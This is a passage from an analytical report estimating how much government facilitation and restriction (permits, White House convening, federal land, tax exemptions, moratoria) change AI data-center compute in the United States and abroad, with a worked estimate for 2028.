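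The exemption can't account for all of the site's speed. Colossus 2 started in a warehouse of about a million square feet that had stood since 2023, while Crusoe and Amazon had to put up their buildings first. A careful comparison would measure Crusoe's and Amazon's build times from when their buildings were finished, or leave Colossus 2 out.

Some of the compute was probably additional worldwide, at least at first. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 started running in October 2025, around the time Microsoft said it had chips it couldn't plug in. A powered building was then worth more than another batch of chips. By spring 2026 chips were scarcer, so if the Memphis site had been delayed, its chips would more likely have gone to another company's data center.

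### How much build times vary

Even a large difference in build time between two sites can be ordinary variation rather than an effect of government help. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025 took, or were forecast to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. If build times are roughly normally distributed, a range that wide among about a dozen sites implies a standard deviation of around nine months.

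With $n$ sites in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a difference in average build time stands out from chance only if it is larger than about:

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma$ at nine months, the threshold for a single pair of sites is 25 months. The largest gap in the table, between Abilene and Colossus 2, is 13 months. With ten sites in each group, a policy would need to save about eight months for the difference to be detectable. Detecting a saving of three months would take about 70 sites in each group, more gigawatt campuses than exist. Better matching helps a lot because halving the standard deviation cuts the number of sites needed to a quarter.

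Measurement error makes small effects even harder to detect. Published figures for how long the first phase at Abilene took range from 12 to 16 months, depending on what was counted. Cleanview's 12 months starts when the walls went up, while Epoch AI's 16 months runs from land clearing until the first building was fully running. Carnegie's 13 months fits the time from land clearing to the first delivery of chips. If two sites were measured in different ways, a comparison could show a four-month difference that has nothing to do with policy.

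Epoch AI's method can also hide a real effect. It normally assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, unless images show that cooling or power equipment is missing. If a government helped a developer finish this last stage in 100 days, the data might still show 150. Epoch AI also infers power from estimates of cooling capacity, which can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although the errors have been much smaller where it could check them.

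Forecasts are another possible baseline. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 1 GW in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. According to its later figures, the sites were about two, four and four months late, respectively. If government help had saved one of these sites three months, that would have been about the size of an ordinary forecasting error.

A larger sample gives little sign that location matters once construction starts. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) tracked 138 American projects due in 2025, totaling 9 GW, by satellite each week. The median build was five months faster than in earlier data, and large sites were often as fast as small ones. Timelines were also similar across regions. If state policies had a big effect on construction speed, regional differences should have been larger.

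SynMax sells this kind of forecast and gives few details of the spread, but its best example shows how much construction methods matter. Meta set the speed record for a single project by installing chips in fabric structures before the permanent buildings were ready. Yet its average across 11 projects was slower than the industry's, even though it had the same money and influence throughout.

Governments can affect whether projects get built as well as how quickly, and many projects never start. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, with over 30 GW of capacity, that developers had said would open in 2026. By April it expected only around 200 of them, with about 10 GW, to open that year. If government help determines which third of the capacity gets built, comparing build times among completed projects will miss its main effect.

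### What a closer match would need

Sites that governments favour may be built faster for reasons unrelated to the help. Officials like to support projects that will succeed while they are in office, so they may choose developers that already have land, money and turbines. A developer may also send its best crews and earliest chips to the campus that a president has praised. Both practices make help look more effective than it is. When officials step in to rescue projects already in trouble, help looks less effective than it is.

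Crusoe's campus for Google in Armstrong County, Texas, is probably the best comparison for estimating the effect of the White House's support for Stargate. It has the same developer, state and early designs as a Stargate campus, but was not part of the White House event. It started a year later, when turbines and electricians were harder to find, so a researcher would have to adjust for those shortages. Even then, comparing a single pair of campuses could rule out only an enormous effect.

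Permit rules are easier to study, because boundaries sometimes put similar projects under different regulators. The border between Tennessee and Mississippi is a flawed test, because xAI chose which side to put its turbines on. A better test would use projects whose developers chose their sites before they knew how strict the regulator would be.

The records should also start when a developer applies for power or permits, and include projects the developer later abandons. Records that start at land clearing leave out the period when officials can help most. A state that cut its approval time from two years to six months would then show no improvement in the data.

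### Time to power by country

Differences between countries are larger than those between American regions, but there is much less data on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100 MW data center takes to get from project approval to its first running chips. Their shortest estimate is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, followed by 24 in the United States. They estimate 34 months for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany.

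These figures are informed judgements, not averages of national records. For the United States, the researchers examined 20 projects in Epoch AI's data, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects, then used the midpoint of 24 months. The adjustment added five months to the midpoint, more than the two-month gap between the United States and the UAE, so the estimates are weak evidence of which country is faster.

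The figures for other countries are based on fewer cases. For India's grid, Phillips-Robins and colleagues rely mainly on two projects by the American company Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai, which they count as taking about three and a half years. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say Colt took six years to open a data center in Mumbai after buying the land, so the choice of starting point alone can add years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in the American estimate and moderate to low confidence in the rest.

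The definition of approval also limits what the comparison can show about government help. Timing is meant to start once a project has its major permits and a confirmed source of power, so it excludes much of the work that a helpful government would speed up, though it includes the wait for a grid connection to be built. The American figure also assumes a favourable state such as Texas.

Grid rules are the most plausible policy behind the differences. Texas lets new power plants connect before the surrounding grid has been upgraded, and cuts their output if the lines are overloaded. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new plants connect in two to three years in Texas, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. A gap of three years or more is big enough to stand out from normal variation, though Texas also differs from other states in its land and separate grid.

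A country that builds data centers faster may only be drawing projects from slower countries, without adding to the world's compute. Some developers are reportedly moving from Germany to Belgium because of the German grid backlog. If they open the same capacity in Belgium when they would have opened it in Germany without the backlog, Europe loses no compute. If they open it a year later, Europe loses a year of that capacity. The country figures can't distinguish these cases because they don't track individual developers.

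### Europe's gigafactories

Government help for the EU's AI gigafactories has been slow. In June 2025, when Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission had 76 expressions of interest from possible builders. EuroHPC JU did not open bidding until July 2026. No bids had arrived by late October, and EuroHPC JU moved the deadline from November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often bid at the last minute, so the lack of early bids is weak evidence about their interest.

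EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline for one of the two lots in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) to February 2027, to give member states time to approve their budgets. The original plan was to choose winners in early 2027 and start construction that year, according to the launch statement on the website of the European Documentation Centre at the University of Almería. The programme has therefore added no running compute so far.

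The planned sites are also small by American standards. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), from a European digital policy group, gives minimum sizes of 75,000 AI chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three. At those sizes, and with the same chips as Abilene, the seven sites together would have about 1.5 million H100e, roughly the current capacity of Colossus 2. That would still be a major change for Europe. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, its publicly known large AI data centers appear to have less computing power combined than New Carlisle.

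Some private companies have invested without waiting for the programme. Mistral, a French AI developer, committed billions to data centers in Sweden and France in early 2026. Its investment is evidence that Europe would gain substantial compute without the programme. The call could even delay some compute if companies postpone projects they could start now in the hope of winning public money later.

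Much of the promised support is also uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's commitment to buy computing time can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Operators will have to find other customers for most of their capacity, and the rules allow these to be large American cloud companies. If Microsoft leased half of a gigafactory instead of another data hall in Europe, that half would add nothing to European compute.

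Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, points out that the chips in the gigafactories will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. If chips are still scarce when the sites open, Europe's gain will mostly be a loss to buyers elsewhere. More of it could add to the world's total compute if the memory shortage has eased by then.

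### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In the UAE, two governments had to act before any advanced chips could run. The Emirati government supports a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi led by the local AI company G42, while the United States controls exports of the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the start of work on the first 1 GW in May 2025 and described the campus as part of a new technology agreement between the two governments.

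*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete by December 2026, about 19 months later, though a complete building can still lack working chips. The pace is close to Carnegie's estimate of 22 months, which relied heavily on a forecast for this campus and left out the war with Iran. In Carnegie's scenario for a short war, construction takes six months longer, which would put the UAE behind the United States.

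American permission for the chips was a strong form of help from the UAE's point of view, because Nvidia could not legally supply a large campus without it. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that in July 2026 the United States removed the licence requirement for G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the country. But the United States had created that obstacle itself, so the effect of the permission depends on the baseline. It could account for nearly all of the campus's advanced computing compared with keeping the export controls in place, but it added nothing compared with a world without them.

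The campus probably diverts more compute from other places than it adds to the world total. If its first 200 MW is IT power and resembles the first two buildings at Abilene, it needs about 100,000 chips. In a year when Nvidia has asked TSMC for more production than it can provide, most of those chips would otherwise have gone to other customers, many of them American. The campus would add to the world total only if those customers had no powered space for the chips. American developers would not necessarily have less compute, though, because part of the campus is for OpenAI.

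### State-directed building in China

The Chinese state is more closely involved in building data centers than the American government is, but China's known sites are much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Based on Epoch AI's figures at the time, that 7% is about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI separately lists Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at about 66,000 H100e in September 2025. By comparison, the first building at Abilene has 127,000 H100e.

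The comparison is a poor test of government help because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips. Its result is consistent with a chip shortage limiting compute, since land and power from the state add little without more chips. State support for chip production could add more. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, so if state support raised Ascend output, the extra chips would mostly add to the world total rather than being diverted from Nvidia's other customers.

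Installed capacity may also overstate how much computing Chinese sites do, and there are few reliable figures for how fully they are used. A site with 80,000 H100e that was busy only 30% of the time would do as much work as 24,000 H100e running constantly. At the 70% that Carnegie assumes in its model, it would do as much as 56,000. Finding enough customers to raise use from 30% to 70% would therefore add more computing than building a third of another site, but only the construction would count toward an official target for installed capacity.

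## What happens when governments refuse, restrict or withdraw help

If government help causes compute, withdrawing that help should reduce or delay compute. A withdrawal can also show where relocated compute goes, because a developer that loses its permit must use a second-best plan it would not otherwise have needed, whether that is to cancel, wait, redesign the project or build somewhere else.

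Several American governments became less helpful to data centers in 2026.

| Restriction | Date | Capacity exposed | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico's refusal of a pipeline route | March 2026 | 2.2 GW campus | Redesign and possible delay |
| New Jersey's refusal of an air permit | By mid-2026 | 400 MW of on-site engines | Opening at risk |
| New York's pause on state permits | Since July 2026 | Nearly 12 GW of grid requests | None measured |
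| Washington State's partial tax repeal | Since July 2026 | Existing data centers | None measured |
| Texas's pause on environmental permits | September to November 2026 | About 18 GW due in 2028 | None measured |
| Local moratoria | Count from October 2026 | About 21 GW | 2.3 GW likely delayed |

### New York and Texas

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers on 14 July 2026. It stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 MW or more until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. According to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the exemptions include local permits,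 state applications that were already complete, and research facilities.

The amount of compute at stake in New York depends heavily on whether one counts grid requests or planned investment. Data centers had requested nearly 12 GW of grid connections in the state by May, including more than 8 GW in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). But Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the state's pipeline at $10 billion, much of it in early planning. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion would pay for a third of a gigawatt, or perhaps 1 GW if it covers only buildings, so most of the 12 GW probably had no firm investment behind it.

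New York is also a poor guide to what a moratorium would do elsewhere. It has the second-highest commercial electricity price in North America, and ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) notes that the state had not attracted the largest data centers. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium too, but the governor vetoed it because it would have stopped a data center in a town that had lost its mill. If moratoria mostly become law where few data centers would be built anyway, their average effect will be smaller than the effect of the same rule in a major market.

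Texas is a major market, and its governor, Greg Abbott, said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he paused new grid connections while the grid operator, ERCOT, audited planned data centers. On 21 September he told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits as well (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The second order mattered more to developers building their own gas plants, because those plants need an air permit but can run without a grid connection.

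The regulator had resumed reviews by 18 November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Shortly before, in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) had written that a long freeze in Texas was the biggest risk to their SemiAnalysis forecast. They expect 62.2 GW of new American data center capacity in 2028, with about 18 GW of it (close to 30%) in Texas. If every one of those Texas projects opened two months late, the loss would be 3 GW-years. If the freeze had lasted until the state's next legislative session ended in May, which Barkin and colleagues thought possible under Abbott's election opponent, the loss would be 12 GW-years by the same calculation.

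The true loss is probably far below 3 GW-years. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order, so the pause was not complete (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). A late permit also doesn't delay any compute if the developer is still waiting for turbines or a building. For example, the gas plant for Stargate's Shackelford County campus needs a Texas air permit, but Epoch AI does not expect the first building there to run until August 2027.

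### Local moratoria

By August, at least 76 local governments had tried to pause or ban data centers, and most had succeeded, according to a National League of Cities count in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Three had passed permanent bans: Marshall County in Indiana, Monterey Park in California and St. Charles in Missouri. SemiAnalysis, which counts more broadly, found over 300 local moratoriums by October.

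Those moratoria delayed very little capacity. SemiAnalysis checked each project in the affected areas and found about 21 GW of planned capacity. Three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). That is 11% of the planned capacity in those areas and 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027. Most of the other projects either already had legal protection or would not need the approval they lacked until the moratorium had expired. The analysis did not cover the Texas permit pause.

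SemiAnalysis sells the forecast that this audit defends, so it has some reason to find few delays. Its estimate of delayed capacity is also rising. In September the estimate was 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW. Since then, Oregon has expanded a freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water permits as well, until July 2027.

Legal protection explains much of the gap between the capacity exposed to moratoria and the capacity they delay, but the limits of that protection are now in dispute. In North Carolina, the developer of a planned 750 MW data center is suing Chatham County over its moratorium. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the developer says it spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit that confirmed the use was allowed. That is a tiny part of the cost of a site that size. If courts protect developers who have spent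 so little, moratoria will mainly stop projects in their earliest stages.

Some places have restricted government help for data centers rather than their construction. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage is building a Stargate campus, approved a rule requiring a referendum on future data center tax incentives above $10 million, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The same article puts the campus's cost at $15 billion, so the threshold is less than 0.1% of the cost. If the campus's later phases go ahead without further incentives, that would be good evidence that they didn't need them.

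### What blocked developers do

After the state refused the pipeline route, the developers of Stargate's New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, redesigned it to use fuel cells. These also run on gas, so the campus still needs a pipeline. Cleanview reports that environmental groups want the federal energy regulator to slow its review, which could delay the project by years. If the campus would otherwise have been ready on time, delaying all of it by one year would lose 2.2 GW-years, over 50 times what the six-day gas permit might have added at Abilene.

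In New Jersey, Nebius is building a data center for Microsoft that depends on 400 MW of ship engines for power. Nebius's partner has repeatedly failed to get a minor air permit for them, and a major permit would take years, if the state granted one at all. A refusal could leave a nearly finished data center without power, even though minor permits look routine when a state approves them in days, as with Crusoe's at Abilene.

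Neither developer is known to have moved its project, which makes sense when an obstacle is temporary. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that getting power to a site in the United States takes about two years, so a developer with a half-ready site would usually open sooner by waiting out a one-year pause than by starting again elsewhere. A developer that has only requested a grid connection loses much less by moving. Pauses are therefore likely to delay advanced projects and relocate early ones, while permanent bans are likely to relocate or cancel both.

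People on opposite sides of the debate expect moratoria to drive projects elsewhere. A critic of broad moratoria quoted by S&P Global warned that they can send projects to jurisdictions with more predictable rules. *Bans and Moratoriums*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of the industry, makes the same prediction and uses it to argue for a federal moratorium. Both have an interest in the claim, and neither counts the projects that moved. Without a count, it is impossible to say how much of a state's loss is also a loss to the country.

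### Counting blocked investment

The published totals are much larger than the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis found.

| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Two years to mid-2025 | $64 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | $130 billion, 75 projects | Blocked or delayed |
| TechSpot, citing Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | $68 billion, 45 projects | Blocked or delayed |
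| Quaglione | Three years to July 2026 | At least $85 billion | Cancelled |

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave the oldest figure. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) both use data from a tracker of local opposition run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which sells detailed reports on that opposition. The tracker's total includes both projects that a council rejected for good and projects waiting for another hearing. The second-quarter projects in that total made up more than half of the large developments 10a Labs started tracking in that period, but the national share may be lower, because a group that studies opposition may be more likely to notice contested projects.

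*The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) counts only cancellations, which total $85 billion. Even if all of them happened in the first half of 2026, they would equal 43% of the $198 billion that Data Center Watch recorded in those six months. Delays therefore probably make up most of the larger total, though Quaglione's figure is a minimum and the two counts may cover different projects.

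Converting these dollars into compute adds another large error. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $198 billion is 6.6 GW. If the announced values cover buildings and power but not chips, the cost is closer to $10 billion per gigawatt and the same total is about 20 GW. Both figures include projects that would have failed anyway or that reopened in another county, so neither measures lost compute.

Other totals don't measure government refusals at all. In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the American data center capacity due that year. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros traced the claim to a Bloomberg article about shortages of electrical parts from China (*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, 2026). Even if the number were right, permit offices could have prevented few of those delays and cancellations.

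### Taking back tax relief

Repealing a tax break is a more direct test of whether the money mattered than imposing a moratorium, because it doesn't take away permission to build. Washington State ended its sales tax exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers in July 2026, according to the Uptime Institute. An existing building can't move to another state, so this repeal differs from most of the tax changes that researchers have studied.

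The repeal could still change where chips are installed. An operator might keep its old servers in Washington longer and install new ones in Oregon. The Washington site would draw as much power as before but do less computing than it would have with new chips, so a researcher counting megawatts would miss the loss. The governor signed the bill in early April, which gave operators about three months to buy servers early, so purchases could fall sharply after July even if the repeal has no lasting effect.

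The tax is probably too small to change many purchases while rents are high. A 9% sales tax would add about $310 million to the $3.45 billion that a 100 MW site might need to spend on chips. That is roughly a month and a half of the site's initial revenue in Carnegie's model.

Virginia's much larger exemption cost the state $1.6 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, and legislators debated ending it in April 2026. The cost grows automatically with companies' purchases, so its rise doesn't show that the exemption causes more building. Moore (2026), in *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, found more than a dozen states cutting back or rewriting their exemptions, and reported that opponents cite signs that much construction would go ahead without the exemptions.

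Repealing Virginia's data center tax exemption would affect the largest data center market in the world. In September, the board of Loudoun County, at the center of that market, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. If building slowed after both changes, a statewide total could not separate the effect of the repeal from that of the pause, though a comparison of Loudoun with other Virginia counties might.

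### Facilitation and the net effect of government

Governments can help data centers and hinder them at the same time. New Mexico exempted Project Jupiter's power plant from its renewable energy rules, and then its Land Office refused the pipeline. The effect of facilitation is therefore different from the net effect of government. Writing $F$ for the effect of help, $L$ for the loss from restrictions and $N$ for the net effect:

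$$F = C(\text{help, limits}) - C(\text{no help, limits})$$

$$L = C(\text{no help, no limits}) - C(\text{no help, limits})$$

$$N = F - L$$

Here $C$ is the capacity running on a given date under each combination of policies. Suppose a country would have 20 GW with neither facilitation nor limits, 17 GW with limits alone and 19 GW with both. Facilitation adds 2 GW, the limits remove 3 GW, and together they reduce capacity by 1 GW.

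An analyst has to pick a baseline for "no limits", such as the rules in force in January 2025, because the phrase can't sensibly mean no laws at all. The choice of baseline matters most when officials help by waiving their own rules, as with the American chip licences for Abu Dhabi.

The federal government raises some of the costs that its help is supposed to lower. In Carnegie's model, moderate server tariffs cost a site nearly three times what federal bonus depreciation saves it, although neither would often change a large technology company's decision about whether to build.

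Federal limits on wind and solar power could matter more, because they affect the supply of electricity. The tax law of July 2025 ended the main credits for wind and solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. A solar farm typically averages about a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so losing 3 GW of solar would remove about as much electricity as the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania is due to supply. Solar farms also don't need gas turbines. But cancelling wind and solar farms would not reduce compute if they would have served other customers, or if chips were scarcer than power.

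### Refusals as an upper bound

A ban can stop projects that would have gone ahead without a subsidy. Suppose a state has ten data centers under development, and only one of them depends on the state's tax exemption. Repealing the exemption would stop one project, while banning data centers would stop all ten. Using the ban's effect to estimate the exemption's effect would therefore give a figure ten times too high.

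The loss from a refusal can still set a ceiling on the gain from help, under certain conditions. Let $C_b$ be capacity under a ban, $C_n$ capacity with ordinary permission but no help, and $C_h$ capacity with help. If a ban is at least as harmful to developers as losing the help, $C_b \le C_n$, and so:

$$C_h - C_n \le C_h - C_b$$

The left side is the gain from help, and the right side is the loss when a government that was helping bans construction instead. This comparison works only if the projects were receiving the help before the ban. Otherwise, the loss is just $C_n - C_b$, which doesn't limit how many extra projects a subsidy could attract.

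Local help could therefore account for much more than 11% of capacity in the areas with moratoria. The 11% figure from the SemiAnalysis audit measures the effect of temporary pauses that mostly spared approved projects, not the effect of a full ban. A developer may also have received help with roads or zoning years before a moratorium, and the moratorium doesn't undo that help.

The effect of refusals is also hard to measure because it is delayed. New York's order was less than five months old in early December 2026, and a data center takes two or three years to build, so most of the capacity the order prevents would have opened in 2028 or later. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction. The capacity running in 2027 will therefore reveal almost nothing about how large an effect the 2026 refusals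 had.

Developers' filings will change sooner. If the companies behind New York's 12 GW of grid requests withdraw them and file new ones in Pennsylvania or Ohio, that would suggest relocation. If they withdraw them and file nothing new, either the requests were speculative or the country has lost the projects. Researchers could partly distinguish these two cases by checking which companies had bought land or ordered equipment before July.

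## A worked estimate of the additional compute

No published source seems to estimate how much government facilitation adds to AI compute. The estimate below is an original calculation for the end of 2028, and several of its inputs are judgements rather than measurements. In the central case, facilitation adds about 1.1 GW in the United States (1.1% of the capacity expected there) and 0.6 GW worldwide (0.4%).

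### The nearest published estimates

The compute forecast by Europe 2031 includes a scenario in which Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and raises its share of the world's AI compute from 5% to 15% by 2031. On a forecast total of 373 GW, the extra ten points equal 37 GW. The world total stays the same, while the United States loses about nine points and China loses 1.5. Because the 15% is a target, the scenario shows whose shares would fall if Europe reached it but doesn't estimate what any particular kind of help would achieve.

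A forecast from the energy research firm BNEF gives something closer to an upper bound. BNEF estimates that American data center capacity would grow by as much as 207 GW between 2023 and 2033 if chip shipments were the only limit, but it expects energy constraints to reduce that growth by 63 GW. Government help that removed all of these constraints could therefore add tens of gigawatts in the United States by 2033. But BNEF also says companies might send more of the chips abroad or buy fewer of them if the constraints remain. If the chips would otherwise run abroad, new American sites would mostly move compute rather than add to it.

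### The method in round numbers

The calculation starts with the helped capacity likely to be running by the chosen date and multiplies it by three percentages. Suppose governments help 10 GW of data centers, and 25% of that would not have been running at those sites by then without the help. Other sites would have made up for most of the 2.5 GW, so only 40% of it, or 1 GW, is a gain before counting chips. If chips exist for half of that without taking them from other data centers, the additional compute is:

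$$10\ \text{GW} \times 25\% \times 40\% \times 50\% = 0.5\ \text{GW}$$

That would be about 0.8% of a world total of 60 GW. As in the additionality formula, each percentage applies only to what remains after the previous step.

### Forecasts of total capacity

Forecasts of the world's AI capacity in 2028 differ by a factor of almost eight. The lowest, reported by TechNode Global, is from the property consultancy Knight Frank, which expects capacity to grow from 8 GW in 2025 to 27 GW. That is almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power.

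The highest projection comes from Europe 2031, which starts from the same 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and has the yearly growth factor falling from 2.2 to 1.25 by 2031. If that factor falls by a constant ratio each year, the total reaches about 210 GW at the end of 2028 and 375 GW at the end of 2030. An earlier Europe 2031 draft cites, as the source of its projection, a forecast of 300 GW by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, a research group.

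Some forecasts for the United States cover only AI data centers, while others cover all data centers. The think tank CSIS (2025) forecast 84 GW for American AI by 2030. Its table also lists a forecast from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) of 74 to 132 GW for all American data centers by 2028, and one from the research organisation RAND of 327 GW for AI worldwide by 2030. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extended current trends to about 100 GW for American AI at the end of the decade. The headline of DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) gives 118 GW for 2030.

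| Forecast | Coverage | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank | World, AI | 27 GW | – |
| Europe 2031 | World, AI | About 210 GW (interpolated) | About 375 GW (interpolated) |
| AI Futures Project | World, AI | – | 300 GW |
| RAND | World, AI | – | 327 GW |
| Anthropic | US, AI | At least 50 GW | – |
| CSIS | US, AI | – | 84 GW |
| Ostrovsky | US, AI | – | 100 GW |
| LBNL | US, all data centers | 74–132 GW | – |
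| DIGITIMES | US, data centers | – | 118 GW |
| **Used in this estimate** | **World, AI** | **150 GW** | **260 GW** |
| **Used in this estimate** | **US, AI** | **100 GW** | **175 GW** |

This estimate lowers Europe 2031's world forecasts by about 30%, because the outlook for chips has weakened since June. In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030, according to TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*. It also cut its forecast of the chips' power demand by a third, according to the newsletter 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026). Slower expected growth in wattage per chip accounts for 60% of the 2030 cut in power, so the number of chips should fall much less than their total power demand.

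The American figures are two-thirds of the world's, slightly below the share Europe 2031 forecasts for that year. They imply that American AI capacity grows from roughly 44 GW at the end of 2026 by about 56 GW over 2027 and 2028 combined. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of new American data centers in 2027, and Goldman Sachs says another 52 GW could open in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). If both forecasts are right, AI chips would need to use a little over 60% of this new capacity.

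Some forecasters expect less building. Synergy Research counts 45 GW in the whole American pipeline over the next few years (Haranas, 2026, *US Data Center Capacity Will ‘Double’ Despite ‘Local’ Concerns*). The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that only about 25 GW would open in 2027. In reply, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) pointed to 40 campuses in advanced construction that should open more than 24 GW that year by themselves. Most of these campuses already have cooling and electrical equipment installed outside, which is better evidence than a guess.

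### Helped capacity and what would have happened without it

The table gives low, central and high values for each form of help in the United States. The last column is the product of the central values, before allowing for chips.

| Form of help | Helped and running, end of 2028 | Not running there without help | Not offset by other US sites | Left before chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | 2 / **5** / 8 GW | 5 / **15** / 40% | 10 / **30** / 60% | 0.23 GW |
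| Land | 0 / **0.5** / 1.2 GW | 20 / **40** / 70% | 10 / **20** / 50% | 0.04 GW |
| Permits | 5 / **15** / 30 GW | 10 / **20** / 35% | 40 / **60** / 80% | 1.80 GW |
| Guarantees | 0.8 / **1** / 2 GW | 0 / **5** / 20% | 30 / **50** / 70% | 0.03 GW |
| Purchases | 0 / **0.2** / 0.4 GW | 20 / **40** / 70% | 30 / **50** / 80% | 0.04 GW |

**Convening.** Developers plan about 8.4 GW at the six Stargate sites that followed the White House event. The central case includes only 5 GW because Epoch AI projects that most of the sites won't be finished until the last quarter of 2028, so even a short delay would push some capacity into 2029. The estimate excludes Abilene because Crusoe planned it before the event. The 15% is low because other developers were already working on several of the sites. The 30% reflects that OpenAI and Oracle were expanding anyway and could have leased space elsewhere.

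**Land.** SB Energy plans to open the first 0.8 GW at Portsmouth in 2028. The central case uses 0.5 GW because a developer with a federal site must still arrange a lease, environmental review, power, financing and construction, as Bazilian and Owens (2026) emphasise in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*. It counts 40% of that capacity as additional. This share is fairly high because the proposed lease preceded the company's public plans, but the company has many other projects, so most of the capacity would probably have opened elsewhere in the country without the federal site.

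**Permits.** Nobody has counted the data centers that got unusually fast permits, so the central estimate of 15 GW is the weakest number in the table. It assumes that these data centers make up about a quarter of the 56 GW of new capacity, which is plausible because Texas, which issues quick air permits for gas plants, accounts for close to 30% of the American capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028.

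The 20% comes from the time a faster permit saves. If it saves four months, in line with the evidence from solar projects, then going without it would delay only the capacity due in the last four months of 2028 past the end of the year. If 34 of the 56 GW open in 2028, about 11 GW, or 20% of the total, would open in those four months. The low and high values correspond to savings of roughly two and seven months. The 60% is high because developers with a half-ready site usually wait out a delay instead of moving.

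**Guarantees.** The 1 GW consists of the Crane reactor's output and a small allowance for AEP's upgraded lines. The 5% is low because Microsoft agreed to buy Crane's electricity more than a year before the federal loan. It is unclear how much of the lost power other plants would have replaced, so the table uses 50%.

**Purchases.** The 0.2 GW covers the Army's projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway, which may be only partly open by then. Some military work needs a secure building on a base, but the developers could serve their private customers elsewhere, so the estimate uses 40% and then 50%.

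Each campus counts once, under the form of help that most deserves credit for it. For instance, Stargate's Shackelford County campus counts under convening, although it also needs a state air permit. Adding the percentages for both forms of help would overstate their combined effect. If two independent forms of help would be decisive 30% and 20% of the time, together they would be decisive 44% of the time, not 50%. Either one would be enough in 6% of cases, and adding the percentages counts those cases twice.

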